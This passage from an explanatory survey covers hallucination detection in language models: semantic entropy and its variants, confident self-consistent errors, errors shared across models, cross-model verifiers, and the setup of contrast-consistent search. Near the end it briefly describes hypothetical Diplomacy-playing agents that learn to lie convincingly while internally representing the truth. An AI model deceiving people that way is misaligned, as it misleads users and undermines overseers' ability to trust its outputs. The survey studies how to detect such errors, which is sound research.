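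Their experiments give some idea of how common unstable errors are. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions, with instructions that asked only for an answer. Of the questions the models got wrong at first, they answered 62% correctly under at least one variation. Counting a single success is a generous standard, and in the median case only 13–17% of the 30 paraphrases produced the right answer. Still, the result agrees with the *Nature* paper's view that many factual errors are unstable, at least in small models.

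### When two answers mean the same

The calculation depends on how the answers are grouped, and the right grouping depends on the question. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which their grouping went wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in different groups and flagged a confabulation. The answers were compatible, and either would do for most purposes, but the year alone isn't enough for someone who needs the exact day.

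Entailment models don't apply the rule consistently either. In another of the paper's examples, some samples placed refineries and power plants in the "industrial sector" of construction and others in the "heavy industrial sector". Strictly, the first doesn't entail the second, but the method grouped them together, which happened to be the useful decision. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, found grouping particularly unstable when the answers differ in length, and combined several signals of similarity to make it more stable.

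Other proposals make the boundaries between groups less strict. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes kernel language entropy, which gives every pair of answers a degree of similarity and computes an entropy from all the similarities together. If the answers fall into clean, unrelated groups, the result is the same as semantic entropy. If the answers are related but not equivalent, like the year and the date, kernel language entropy can reflect that.

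Another option is to replace the entailment model with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups answers by their position in this space and loses little accuracy. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) also uses embeddings, with a threshold for how close two answers must be to share a group. The threshold makes explicit how finely answers are separated, but someone still has to choose it, and a value that suits dates may not suit drug targets. For example, "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" are almost the same text, so a loose threshold could group the right target with a wrong one.

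### Reducing the cost

A semantic entropy score requires 5 to 10 times as much computation as a single answer, according to Kossen and colleagues. Grouping the answers by meaning adds more. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so if no two agree, the method may need up to 90 entailment checks, one in each direction for each pair.

Kossen and colleagues avoid most of this with semantic entropy probes. They sample ten answers to each question in a set, compute the semantic entropy and label the question "high" or "low". They then train a linear probe to predict the label from the model's activations while it produces a single answer. Training the probe requires many samples but no gold labels, and using it requires almost no extra computation. The probe also works on activations from the last token of the question, before the model has generated any of its answer.

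Across models and datasets, the probes distinguished high from low semantic entropy with an AUROC between about 0.7 and 0.95. The top of that range is partly misleading because one dataset contained many yes/no questions. Such questions tend to have low semantic entropy because they allow few meanings, so a probe could score well on that dataset just by recognising them. Kossen and colleagues found better evidence when they gave Llama 2 7B passages containing the answers to trivia questions. Accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions also fell, although the probe had been trained without such passages.

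The probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on gold labels when both were tested on familiar kinds of question. On unfamiliar datasets they scored 2 to 10 AUROC points higher, depending on the model. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to read from a model's activations than correctness, because uncertainty is a property of the model itself while correctness depends on facts outside it. The probes were still less accurate than semantic entropy computed from ten samples. Like semantic entropy, they also miss wrong answers that the model always repeats, because they are trained to put those answers in the "low" class.

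*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes less compute and doesn't measure meaning. It computes the entropy of the model's token probabilities at each step of one answer, then compares the average and the highest of these values with those from a reference set of correct answers. Across ten models and eight question sets, the resulting score was statistically indistinguishable from methods that need several samples. This challenges the view that meaning must be separated from wording, because token entropies mix the two. Building the reference set takes gold labels, but the paper also describes a version that uses unlabelled answers and assumes that most of them are right.

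### Meanings that never turn up

Using fewer samples saves money but makes the estimator underestimate semantic entropy more, because both versions treat the groups in the sample as the only ones. Suppose a model spreads its answers evenly over 100 meanings. Its true semantic entropy is $\ln 100$, about 4.61, but ten samples can never produce an estimate above $\ln 10$, about 2.30. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey of such methods, reports this bias in both the standard and the discrete versions. It also reports that estimating how many meanings the model could have produced can correct the bias, as *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) proposes.

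Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, take a Bayesian approach. They start with a belief about how the model distributes probability over meanings and update it with each sampled answer. Their estimate is the average entropy under that belief. Suppose three meanings are possible and every distribution over them is equally plausible at the start. After two samples with the same meaning, the discrete estimate is 0, while the Bayesian one is 0.78. After ten matching samples, the Bayesian estimate falls to 0.47. In practice, nobody knows how many meanings are possible, so the researchers learn a typical range from 200 questions in each dataset.

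The Bayesian estimator also uses the probability of each sampled sentence as a lower limit on the probability of its meaning. If there are five possible meanings and one sampled sentence has a probability of 0.9, the entropy can be at most 0.46, instead of 1.61, so even a single sample is informative. Finally, the method keeps sampling until its estimate is precise enough, so easy questions use fewer samples than hard ones. On average it needed 41% fewer samples than the original estimators to reach the same AUROC. The benefit is greatest when samples are scarce. For Llama 2 on trivia questions, the Bayesian estimator scored 0.737 with two samples, against 0.670 for the discrete version, and 0.763 against 0.734 with five.

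Evidential semantic entropy treats unseen meanings as ignorance that the score should include. *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a question about whose coronation William Walton's march "Crown Imperial" was for. The table shows two possible models that give the same five answers with different probabilities. Two of the answers are spellings of "George VI", and the entropies are in nats.

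| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| George VI | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Queen Elizabeth II | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Queen Elizabeth | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Edward VIII | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Answers never sampled | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Semantic entropy | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Evidential semantic entropy | 1.27 | 1.52 |

The second model is less certain, since 60% of its probability lies on answers that were not sampled. Rescaling the probabilities of the sampled groups to sum to one removes that difference. The evidential version keeps the missing probability and divides it equally among all the options, including one for "something else". With five options, each receives 0.04 in the first case and 0.12 in the second. The method also splits the probability of a vague answer such as "Queen Elizabeth" between its possible meanings, Elizabeth II and another Elizabeth.

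Across 40 combinations of ten models and four datasets, the evidential version beat semantic entropy and six other methods significantly more often than expected by chance. The improvements were small in the cases that Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues report in detail. On trivia questions, AUROC rose from 0.817 to 0.832 for Llama 2 7B and from 0.786 to 0.804 for a 40-billion-parameter Falcon model. The method works only for short answers, because any particular long sentence is so improbable that almost all of the probability would count as unseen. It also requires access to the model's probabilities.

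Two of their examples suggest that unseen probability, the share on answers outside the sample, might help a little to detect errors even when the samples agree. The Falcon model wrongly named Charles Dickens as the creator of Sergeant Cuff, a Wilkie Collins character. The semantic entropy was 0, but the unseen probability was 20%. When the model correctly gave "albedo" as the term for how much light a heavenly body reflects, the semantic entropy was also 0, and the unseen probability was 10%. Two chosen examples can't establish a pattern, and some of the unseen probability will have belonged to other spellings of the same answer.

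### Newer models

The models in the *Nature* experiments are several generations old, and the method's lead looks less secure on newer ones. Ciosek and colleagues compared discrete semantic entropy, computed from five samples, with the log-probability of a single answer. On trivia questions, the AUROCs were 0.73 and 0.59 for Llama 2, but 0.69 and 0.67 for Mistral Small, a model from 2025. On simple maths problems, the gap for Mistral Small was still wide, at 0.87 against 0.65.

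*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also found that results depend on the model. On trivia questions, semantic entropy was better than a supervised probe at finding errors by Llama and Ministral, but worse at finding errors by Qwen. Qwen's semantic entropy was close to zero on many questions, so it varied too little to rank those answers.

The closest test for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, is by Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. They ran three open models on 17 sets of questions and measured agreement as the share of samples that gave the most frequent answer. This isn't semantic entropy, but both measures depend on how concentrated the answers are, and grouping these answers by meaning is trivial because they were numbers or multiple-choice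 letters. They also asked the models to state their confidence as a number. The table gives the average AUROC for predicting whether an answer was right.

| Subject | Agreement, 8 samples | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Both combined, 2 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.794 | 0.814 | 0.842 |
| Science and related subjects | 0.755 | 0.783 | 0.802 |
| Humanities and related subjects | 0.713 | 0.726 | 0.749 |

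Agreement was a weaker signal than stated confidence on average, though it did better on law questions and on the hard AIME problems. In one model, it was also much less informative after long reasoning than after short reasoning, which fits Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike. Agreement still added information that stated confidence lacked, since using both signals with two samples beat using either alone with eight.

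In *Clustered Self-Assessment*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026) sample answers, group them by meaning, and present the groups to the same model as a multiple-choice question with "None of the above" as an extra option. The confidence score is the probability that the model gives to the option containing its original answer. On seven Qwen and Gemma models, this was more accurate than semantic entropy, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94 on trivia questions. When they skipped the grouping and listed the raw samples as options, the score for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 fell from 0.940 to 0.874, because the model split its probability among answers that meant the same thing. Grouping by meaning was therefore still useful on these models, even though semantic entropy was not the best way to use the groups.

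## Why a confident, consistent falsehood passes

### One model in two worlds

Suppose a bridge opened in 1932, every article about it gives that date, and a language model trained on those articles always answers "1932". In a second world, the bridge opened in 1934, but an early guidebook misprinted the date as 1932 and every later article copied the mistake. The training text is identical in the two worlds, so the same training procedure produces the same model. Its semantic entropy is zero in both worlds, even though its answer is false in the second.

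The argument applies to any score $s$ that depends only on the answer distribution $p(\cdot\mid x)$ for a question $x$. If $p$ is the same in both worlds, $s(p)$ is too, so any rule based on the score accepts "1932" in both worlds or in neither. Drawing more samples improves the estimate of $p$ but doesn't change $p$.

Activations don't help either, because they are the same in both worlds. Even a probe trained on gold labels for other questions would give "1932" the same score in both. Telling the worlds apart requires information that differs between them, such as the date on the bridge's plaque. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, similarly conclude that a model's own distribution can show how confident the model is, but not whether that confidence is warranted.

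*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that an error detector trained only on correct statements typically can't learn to recognise false ones. Detection becomes feasible when the detector is also given examples labelled as false.

### When agreement is still evidence

A thermometer can't identify an infection, but a fever is evidence of one because people with infections have fevers more often than people without. In the same way, agreement is evidence of truth if a model agrees with itself more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence. Write $R$ for "the answer is right", $W$ for "the answer is wrong" and $U$ for "all the samples agree":

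$$P(R\mid U)=\frac{P(U\mid R)\,P(R)}{P(U\mid R)\,P(R)+P(U\mid W)\,P(W)}.$$

The table shows results on 1,000 questions for a hypothetical model that answers 80% correctly and is unanimous on 90% of those. In one case it is also unanimous on 30% of the questions it gets wrong, and in the other on 80%.

| | 30% of wrong answers unanimous | 80% of wrong answers unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Right and unanimous | 720 | 720 |
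| Wrong and unanimous | 60 | 160 |
| Accuracy when unanimous | 92% | 82% |
| Accuracy when not unanimous | 36% | 67% |

Suppose a model is unanimous on 90% of its correct answers. If it is also unanimous on 30% of its wrong answers, unanimity is useful. If it is unanimous on 80% of them, accepting only unanimous answers raises accuracy by just two percentage points over accepting every answer. At 90%, unanimity carries no information about whether an answer is correct.

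The same calculation is simpler in odds. The model's odds of being right start at 4 to 1, and unanimity multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, $P(U\mid R)/P(U\mid W)$. If $P(U\mid W)$ is 30%, the ratio is 3 and the odds become 12 to 1. If it is 80%, the ratio is 1.125 and the odds become 4.5 to 1.

The starting odds matter as much as the ratio. On a set of common misconceptions where the model is right only 20% of the time, a ratio of 3 turns odds of 1 to 4 into 3 to 4. Most unanimous answers would then be wrong, even though unanimity still makes an answer more likely to be right.

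Unlabelled answers are not enough to calculate the likelihood ratio. In the 30% column, the model is unanimous on 78% of all questions. A model with 50% accuracy that is unanimous on 90% of its right answers and 66% of its wrong ones is also unanimous on 78%, but only 58% of its unanimous answers are right. This is the two-worlds problem applied to a whole set of questions. Someone has to check a sample of answers against gold labels before the agreement rate can indicate accuracy.

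In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 finance questions, mostly from professional exams. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it, translating it or reordering the options, and measured whether the answer stayed the same. Across 23,170 observations, the models were highly consistent on 92.5% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. Highly consistent answers were right 94% of the time, compared with 91% for all answers.

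Keeping only the consistent answers would therefore cut the error rate by about a third, which is useful, but it would leave 1,213 of the 2,014 errors in the accepted set. Raising the threshold barely helps, because in 78% of these consistent errors every variant produced the identical wrong answer. Most of the errors passed even though rewording a question is arguably a harder test than asking it again.

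*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) audited 265,000 samples that members of a graduate course had drawn from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1's most common answer was right 48% of the time overall and 52% of the time when at least 80% of its 50 samples agreed. When the smaller GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step before answering, the corresponding figures were 58% and 72%. Agreement was therefore weaker evidence of a correct answer than in the finance study for GPT-4.1 (a likelihood ratio of about 1.2) and stronger evidence for GPT-4.1 mini (about 1.9). Both models are old, but the comparison shows how much the value of agreement can vary within one model family on the same questions.

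Some evidence also favours consistency. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested ways that need little compute to flag confident errors by a small Apple model that runs on the user's device. A classifier that used only what a user can see in the answer had an AUROC of 0.55, and response length did not help on factual questions. Agreement among five samples was the only signal tested that worked robustly.

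The most general support comes from Nakkiran and colleagues, who found that base models are well calibrated when they answer briefly. But their explanation assumes that the test questions resemble a reasonably large part of the pretraining text, and a short list of widely believed falsehoods doesn't meet that condition.

### Where consistent errors come from

Widespread misconceptions are the clearest source of consistent errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe a model that always names aluminium as the lightest widely used structural metal. The right answer is magnesium, but they found articles and blogs that make the same mistake. Another model always answered that the moon is new when the earth is between it and the sun, although it is full then. This error looks like a confusion of two closely related ideas. These are case studies, and Tan and colleagues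 note that establishing the cause would take access to the training data.

Faulty reasoning can also lead to the same wrong answer every time. Althoubi's comparison of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on and off gives the best controlled evidence. On a set of competition maths problems, two wrong answers to the same problem matched 51% of the time with reasoning on and 38% with it off. The difference persisted when Althoubi compared only problems that both modes had answered wrongly at least twice, so it isn't just a result of the model failing on harder problems with reasoning on.

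The models were also wrong less often with reasoning. Averaged over the comparisons, the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. In terms of Bayes' rule, reasoning raises the prior odds that an answer is right but probably makes agreement weaker evidence that it is. Disagreement between samples is then a less reliable way for a user to find the remaining errors.

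If human raters approve of a false answer, reinforcement learning raises its probability, and a strong enough reward will make the model give it almost every time. Wen and colleagues showed that such training can raise approval without raising accuracy. Ding suggests that similar training may have made GPT-4.1 more repetitive without making it more accurate, but didn't test this.

On multiple-choice questions, some agreement comes only from a model's preference for certain positions, so it can choose the same letter repeatedly even if reordering the options would change its answer. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer kept the same content across the orderings in only 35% of cases, and GPT-4.1's in 56%. Both models chose "D" only about 15% of the time, regardless of which answer was listed there.

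### Measuring self-consistent errors

For each question, Tan and colleagues took the model's answer at temperature zero and drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples meant the same thing, and an inconsistent error otherwise. They used a small entailment model to compare meanings and a larger model to check correctness.

The table gives their counts for TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions.

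| Model | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22% |
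| Qwen2.5 72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that self-consistent errors stay stable or increase as models grow. Their counts fit this only roughly, since they rise steeply from the smallest models and then level off or fall. Self-consistent errors do make up a larger share of all errors at every step up in size, because larger models make far fewer inconsistent errors. A consistency check therefore misses a larger proportion of errors in larger models, even though those models make fewer errors in total.

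The sampling settings affect these counts. Suppose a model can give one of two single-token answers and gives the wrong one a probability of 80% at temperature 1. All 15 samples would then be wrong only 4% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 94%, and all 15 samples would be wrong 40% of the time. Some of these errors would therefore look inconsistent at a higher temperature. The number of samples matters less, since the counts changed little beyond about ten samples.

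The researchers then tested error detectors on each kind of error separately, mixed with an equal number of right answers. The table shows AUROCs averaged over four models and two question sets, TriviaQA and SciQ (science questions).

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
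| Supervised probe, unfamiliar question set | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Supervised probe, familiar question set | 0.81 | 0.91 |

Semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors and between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent ones. The low scores follow partly from how Tan and colleagues defined self-consistent errors. They selected errors on which every sample agreed, then computed semantic entropy from ten samples at the same temperature. Nearly all of these errors must therefore have an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value. No correct answer can have lower entropy, so semantic entropy can at best rank a correct answer equal to one of these errors.

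AUROC counts a tie as half a success. If the wrong answers all have zero entropy and a fraction $q$ of right answers do too, the expected score is $q/2$. An AUROC of 0.46 would therefore result if 92% of right answers were unanimous. The few scores above 0.5 mean that the ten samples sometimes disagreed, presumably because they were fresh draws. The scores on inconsistent errors are high partly because the researchers had selected those errors for disagreement.

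The drops in P(True) and the supervised probes are more informative, because neither method compares samples. P(True) is measured by asking the model whether its answer is true, and the probes are trained on gold labels. Both could in principle have detected a repeated falsehood as easily as an unstable one, but both did worse. One likely reason is that they depend partly on the model's uncertainty, which Kossen and colleagues found easier to predict from activations than correctness is.

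The probes still scored far above chance on self-consistent errors, so they must use something besides uncertainty. This is compatible with the two-worlds argument. A probe trained on labelled answers can learn which kinds of questions a model tends to get wrong, and that improves its guesses on average. But it can't tell that the date for the bridge is wrong if nothing distinguishes that question from others the model gets right.

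### Is uncertainty measurement just clustering?

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that most methods for measuring a language model's uncertainty are "just unsupervised clustering algorithms". Clustering sorts items by similarity, without predefined groups. Measuring how tight and well separated the resulting groups are doesn't show whether they correspond to anything real. Similarly, they argue, a low uncertainty score shows that a model's answers are close together, but not whether they are true.

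Chen and colleagues apply this description to three families of methods. Semantic entropy groups answers explicitly. Graph-based methods link similar answers and estimate how many separate groups the links form. P(True) is supposed to group them implicitly, by checking whether an answer falls in a region of the model's internal space associated with high confidence. Chen and colleagues exempt token-level entropy, ensembles of independently trained models, and classifiers trained on gold labels.

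The description is literally correct for semantic entropy and reasonable for the graph-based methods, but it is a stretch for P(True). The evidence there is a plot of one model's activations, where answers with high and low P(True) fall in different regions. Almost any quantity readable from activations would produce such a plot, including the output of the supervised classifiers that the paper exempts.

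The two-worlds argument separates methods by whether they use any information from outside the model, which explains missed confident errors better than clustering does. Token probability involves no clustering, yet it scored only 0.56 on Tan and colleagues' self-consistent errors, below P(True).

Chen and colleagues report another result that is hard to reconcile with their view that the methods all do the same thing. They took the 10% of answers that each method rated most uncertain, then compared two methods by dividing the number of answers both had picked by the number at least one had picked. For semantic entropy and P(True), the result was 0.08, while two random selections of that size would give about 0.05. Chen and colleagues take this as proof that the scores are unreliable, and they may be right. But if both methods measured the same internal consistency, they should have picked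 more of the same answers.

Chen and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that an uncertainty score should measure what a model believes, so a high score for a confident falsehood is correct and the model is at fault. They reply that such a score is little use as a safeguard, and that researchers already grade these scores against correctness rather than belief. Another is that consistency predicts correctness well enough in practice. They reply that easy cases, where the model is unsure about its errors, dominate the average scores. Tan and colleagues' results support this reply, though the finance results show that the average benefit is real.

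Most of the proposed remedies bring in outside information. One is to split a text into single claims and check each against search engines, databases or formal proofs. Another is conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to build a set of candidate answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If a method is often confident in false answers, its sets must be larger to reach 90%, so comparing set sizes penalises confident errors.

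### Polling several models

A second model is outside information too, provided that it makes different mistakes. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues pooled 25 samples from each of five open models, which gave 125 votes per question. The models came from the Gemma, GPT-oss and Qwen families and had between 4 and 235 billion parameters. The researchers compared five ways of choosing between two possible answers:

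- Take the majority answer.
- Take the answer given with the highest stated confidence.
- Weight each vote by its stated confidence.
- Weight each vote by how popular the model expects the answer to be.
- Take the "surprisingly popular" answer, which gets more votes than the models predicted.

The last rule is designed for cases where the majority is wrong. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 80% wrongly say yes and expect 95% of others to agree. The other 20% know the capital is Harrisburg, but they also know the mistake is common, so they expect 80% to say yes. On average, people predict that 92% will say yes, but only 80% do. "No" is more popular than predicted, so the rule picks it. The rule works only if some voters know the truth and expect most others to miss it.

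No rule consistently beat single answers. On forecasting questions about events after the models' training data ended, every rule performed at chance. The models were much better at predicting how others would vote than at predicting whether an answer was right. On yes/no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by experts, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time.

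One of the other results, on the commonsense questions in Com2Sense, deserves little weight. GPT-oss-120B's single answers were right 65% of the time on average, but the majority answer across its 25 samples was right only 41% of the time. A majority vote can fall that far below the average only if many questions are closely split. Yet changing the temperature changed the majority answer in only 1.5% of cases, which suggests that few questions were closely split. A grading or parsing fault seems more likely than a real effect.

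The researchers also ran a control with no right answers. They gave models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D after each. If the models had nothing in common, their choices should have matched no more often than their individual preferences for certain letters would predict. Some pairs agreed much more often than that, with a coefficient of up to 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

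Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute this to biases that the models share, rather than to shared knowledge. The models may, for example, react the same way to particular characters in a string. The control shows that models can agree even when there is no correct answer. It doesn't show how much of their agreement on real questions comes from shared biases, since a model that knows the answer is less likely to rely on them.

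### Questions chosen because models fail them

The results on Humanity's Last Exam seem to be the strongest evidence that models share misconceptions. The five models' single answers were right between 10% and 28% of the time on questions where random guessing would score 50%. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues interpret this as a systematic tendency toward wrong answers.

The sample was small, at 35 questions, but the larger problem is how they were selected. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes testing every proposed question on leading models and rejecting it if they answered correctly. Because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer, this filter selects yes/no questions on which leading models agree on something false.

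In an invented example, two models each answer 900 of 1,000 yes/no questions correctly, and the second model also misses 80 of the 100 questions that the first gets wrong. On a filtered set of only those 100 questions, the second model scores 20%, although its accuracy on the full set is 90%. If the two models' errors had been independent, it would have scored about 90% on the filtered set as well.

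The low scores show that the five models share errors with the models used for filtering, but not how often a crowd of models is wrong on questions that weren't selected this way.

Wrong reference answers add to the problem. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 physics questions from the exam, 16 of which had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. A question with a wrong reference answer passes the filter because the models' correct answers count as failures. If it is a yes/no question, every model that is right appears to make the same error. Ding also found a few questions in GPQA that seemed ambiguous or mislabelled.

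### How often models share an error

Estimates of how often models make the same mistake range from about 5% to 60%, largely because researchers use different denominators. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' multiple-choice results on two public leaderboards, one covering 349 models and the other 71. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. The pair chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the larger leaderboard and 60% on the smaller, compared with 13% and 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

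Denisov-Blanch and colleagues report that on 53% of the maths problems that several models got wrong, the models converged on the same wrong answer. In a preprint, Tan and colleagues report an overlap of 9.6% and conclude that self-consistent errors rarely overlap between models. In the final version, they replace this figure with a range for other models.

| Source | Starting from | Counted as shared | Share |
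|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, Garg and colleagues | Questions both models got wrong | Both chose the same wrong option | 42% and 60% |
| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues | Maths problems several models got wrong | They converged on one wrong answer | 53% |
| Tan and colleagues, preprint | Qwen2.5 14B's self-consistent errors | Llama 3.1 70B always repeated the error | 9.6% |
| Tan and colleagues, final version | Qwen2.5 7B's self-consistent errors | Another model always repeated the error | 5.4–28.7% |

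These figures can all be correct. Suppose one model makes 100 self-consistent errors and a second model answers 60 of those questions correctly. Of the 40 it gets wrong, it gives the same wrong answer as the first model on 21, including 10 where it repeats that answer in every sample. The models then agree on 53% of the questions both got wrong, although the second repeats only 10% of the first model's self-consistent errors in every sample. The questions also covered different subjects, with Tan and colleagues using trivia and science.

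*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a denominator between these two, counting every pairing of answers in which at least one model is wrong. Its four illustrated pairs of models range from 2% to 47%. It also warns that raw agreement can be misleading because some wrong options are more tempting than others, so two models may choose the same one without having anything unusual in common.

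More recent models also share errors. Of the 4,264 observations that Zhang and colleagues could compare between GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, 159 were consistent errors in both, while they calculated that independent errors would overlap about 45 times. Some of this excess must arise because a few questions are harder than the rest. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions and found that each pair chose the same wrong option on 50% to 71% of the questions both models got wrong. The rate expected by chance, after accounting for each model's preference for certain answer letters, was 27% to 38%. But each pair had only 12 to 15 such questions.

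The highest figures come from forecasting, though they are the hardest to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. People's errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. If an error is the forecast minus the outcome, the shared outcome alone creates some correlation. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

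Tan and colleagues' denominator is more useful for deciding whether to consult a second model, because it shows what share of the first model's consistent errors the second would repeat. The invented model discussed earlier gave 720 right and 160 wrong unanimous answers. If a second model agrees with 85% of the right answers and repeats 20% of the wrong ones, keeping only the answers on which both models agree leaves 612 right and 32 wrong, which raises accuracy from 82% to 95%. If the second model repeats 60% of the wrong answers, accuracy rises only to 86%. In both cases the check also discards 108 right answers.

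### Using a second model as a checker

Tan and colleagues used a second model in a different way, which they call a cross-model probe. The second model, or verifier, reads the question and the first model's answer without writing anything itself. A probe trained on gold labels then predicts from the verifier's activations whether the answer is wrong. The final score combines this prediction, $s_V$, with that of an ordinary probe on the first model, $s_M$:

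$$s = (1-\lambda)\,s_M + \lambda\,s_V.$$

The researchers chose the weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, using a separate set of labelled questions. For self-consistent errors, the combination raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 on familiar question sets and from 0.75 to 0.83 on unfamiliar ones. It also helped slightly with inconsistent errors.

Larger verifiers and verifiers from another family helped more. For Qwen2.5 7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, the ordinary probe scored 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter verifier from the same family raised this to 0.836, and adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879. The probe on Llama 3.1 70B alone scored 0.874, so the first model's activations added almost nothing. With Qwen2.5 72B as the verifier, the best $\lambda$ was 1, which gives the first model no weight. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from using a larger model to judge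 the answer. The method also needs gold labels for training, so it isn't a label-free signal.

Gorbett and Jana's method does work without labels. The verifier again reads the first model's answer, but the score is simply how improbable the verifier finds it. For an answer with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, the cross-model perplexity is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_V(y_t\mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\right),$$

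where $p_V$ is the verifier's probability for each token. In their example, Llama 3 8B confidently answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen2.5 7B gives "1942" a low probability, so the perplexity is high and the answer is flagged. (The right year is 1941.)

On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own token entropy. The advantage didn't depend on the verifier being more capable. But on trivia questions with supporting passages, the first model's own perplexity was sometimes better. For Llama 3 8B checked by Qwen2.5 7B, perplexity scored 0.885 and the cross-model version scored 0.772.

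All these checks miss an error that the verifier has also learned. In the misprinted guidebook example, a second model trained on the same articles would also find "1932" probable. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their errors, which suggests that this limitation may matter more as models improve.

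## Contrast-consistent search: looking for truth inside the model

### What a model represents and what it writes

The two-worlds argument rules out finding an error that all of a model's training supports. It may still be possible to find errors where the model has learned the truth from its training text but writes something false anyway. Burns and colleagues designed contrast-consistent search (CCS) for these errors.

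Such errors are plausible because both facts and misconceptions help a model imitate human writing. For example, if a man in a story is sure that cracking his knuckles will give him arthritis, the misconception helps the model predict what he says, and the fact that it won't helps predict his doctor's reply. Burns and colleagues also imagine agents trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players can gain by lying. The agents might learn to lie convincingly while still representing internally which of their statements are false.

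In either case, a probe might be able to read the truth from the activations even when the output is unreliable. A probe trained on gold labels could do this too, but it might learn any mistakes people made in the labels. CCS replaces the labels with the logical rule that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question. It also requires that the model can judge whether a text is true and that it does so while reading. Burns and colleagues concede that it isn't clear when these conditions hold.

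### From a question to a prediction

The method has six steps:

1. Write each yes/no question $q_i$ out as a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x_i^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x_i^-$).
2. Run both texts through the language model and record the activations $\phi(x_i^+)$ and $\phi(x_i^-)$ at the last token.
3. Normalise the "Yes" activations and the "No" activations separately.
4. Apply a linear probe, which gives each text a score between 0 and 1.
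5. Adjust the probe's weights until the two scores in each pair are consistent and confident.
6. Combine the two scores into one answer per question.

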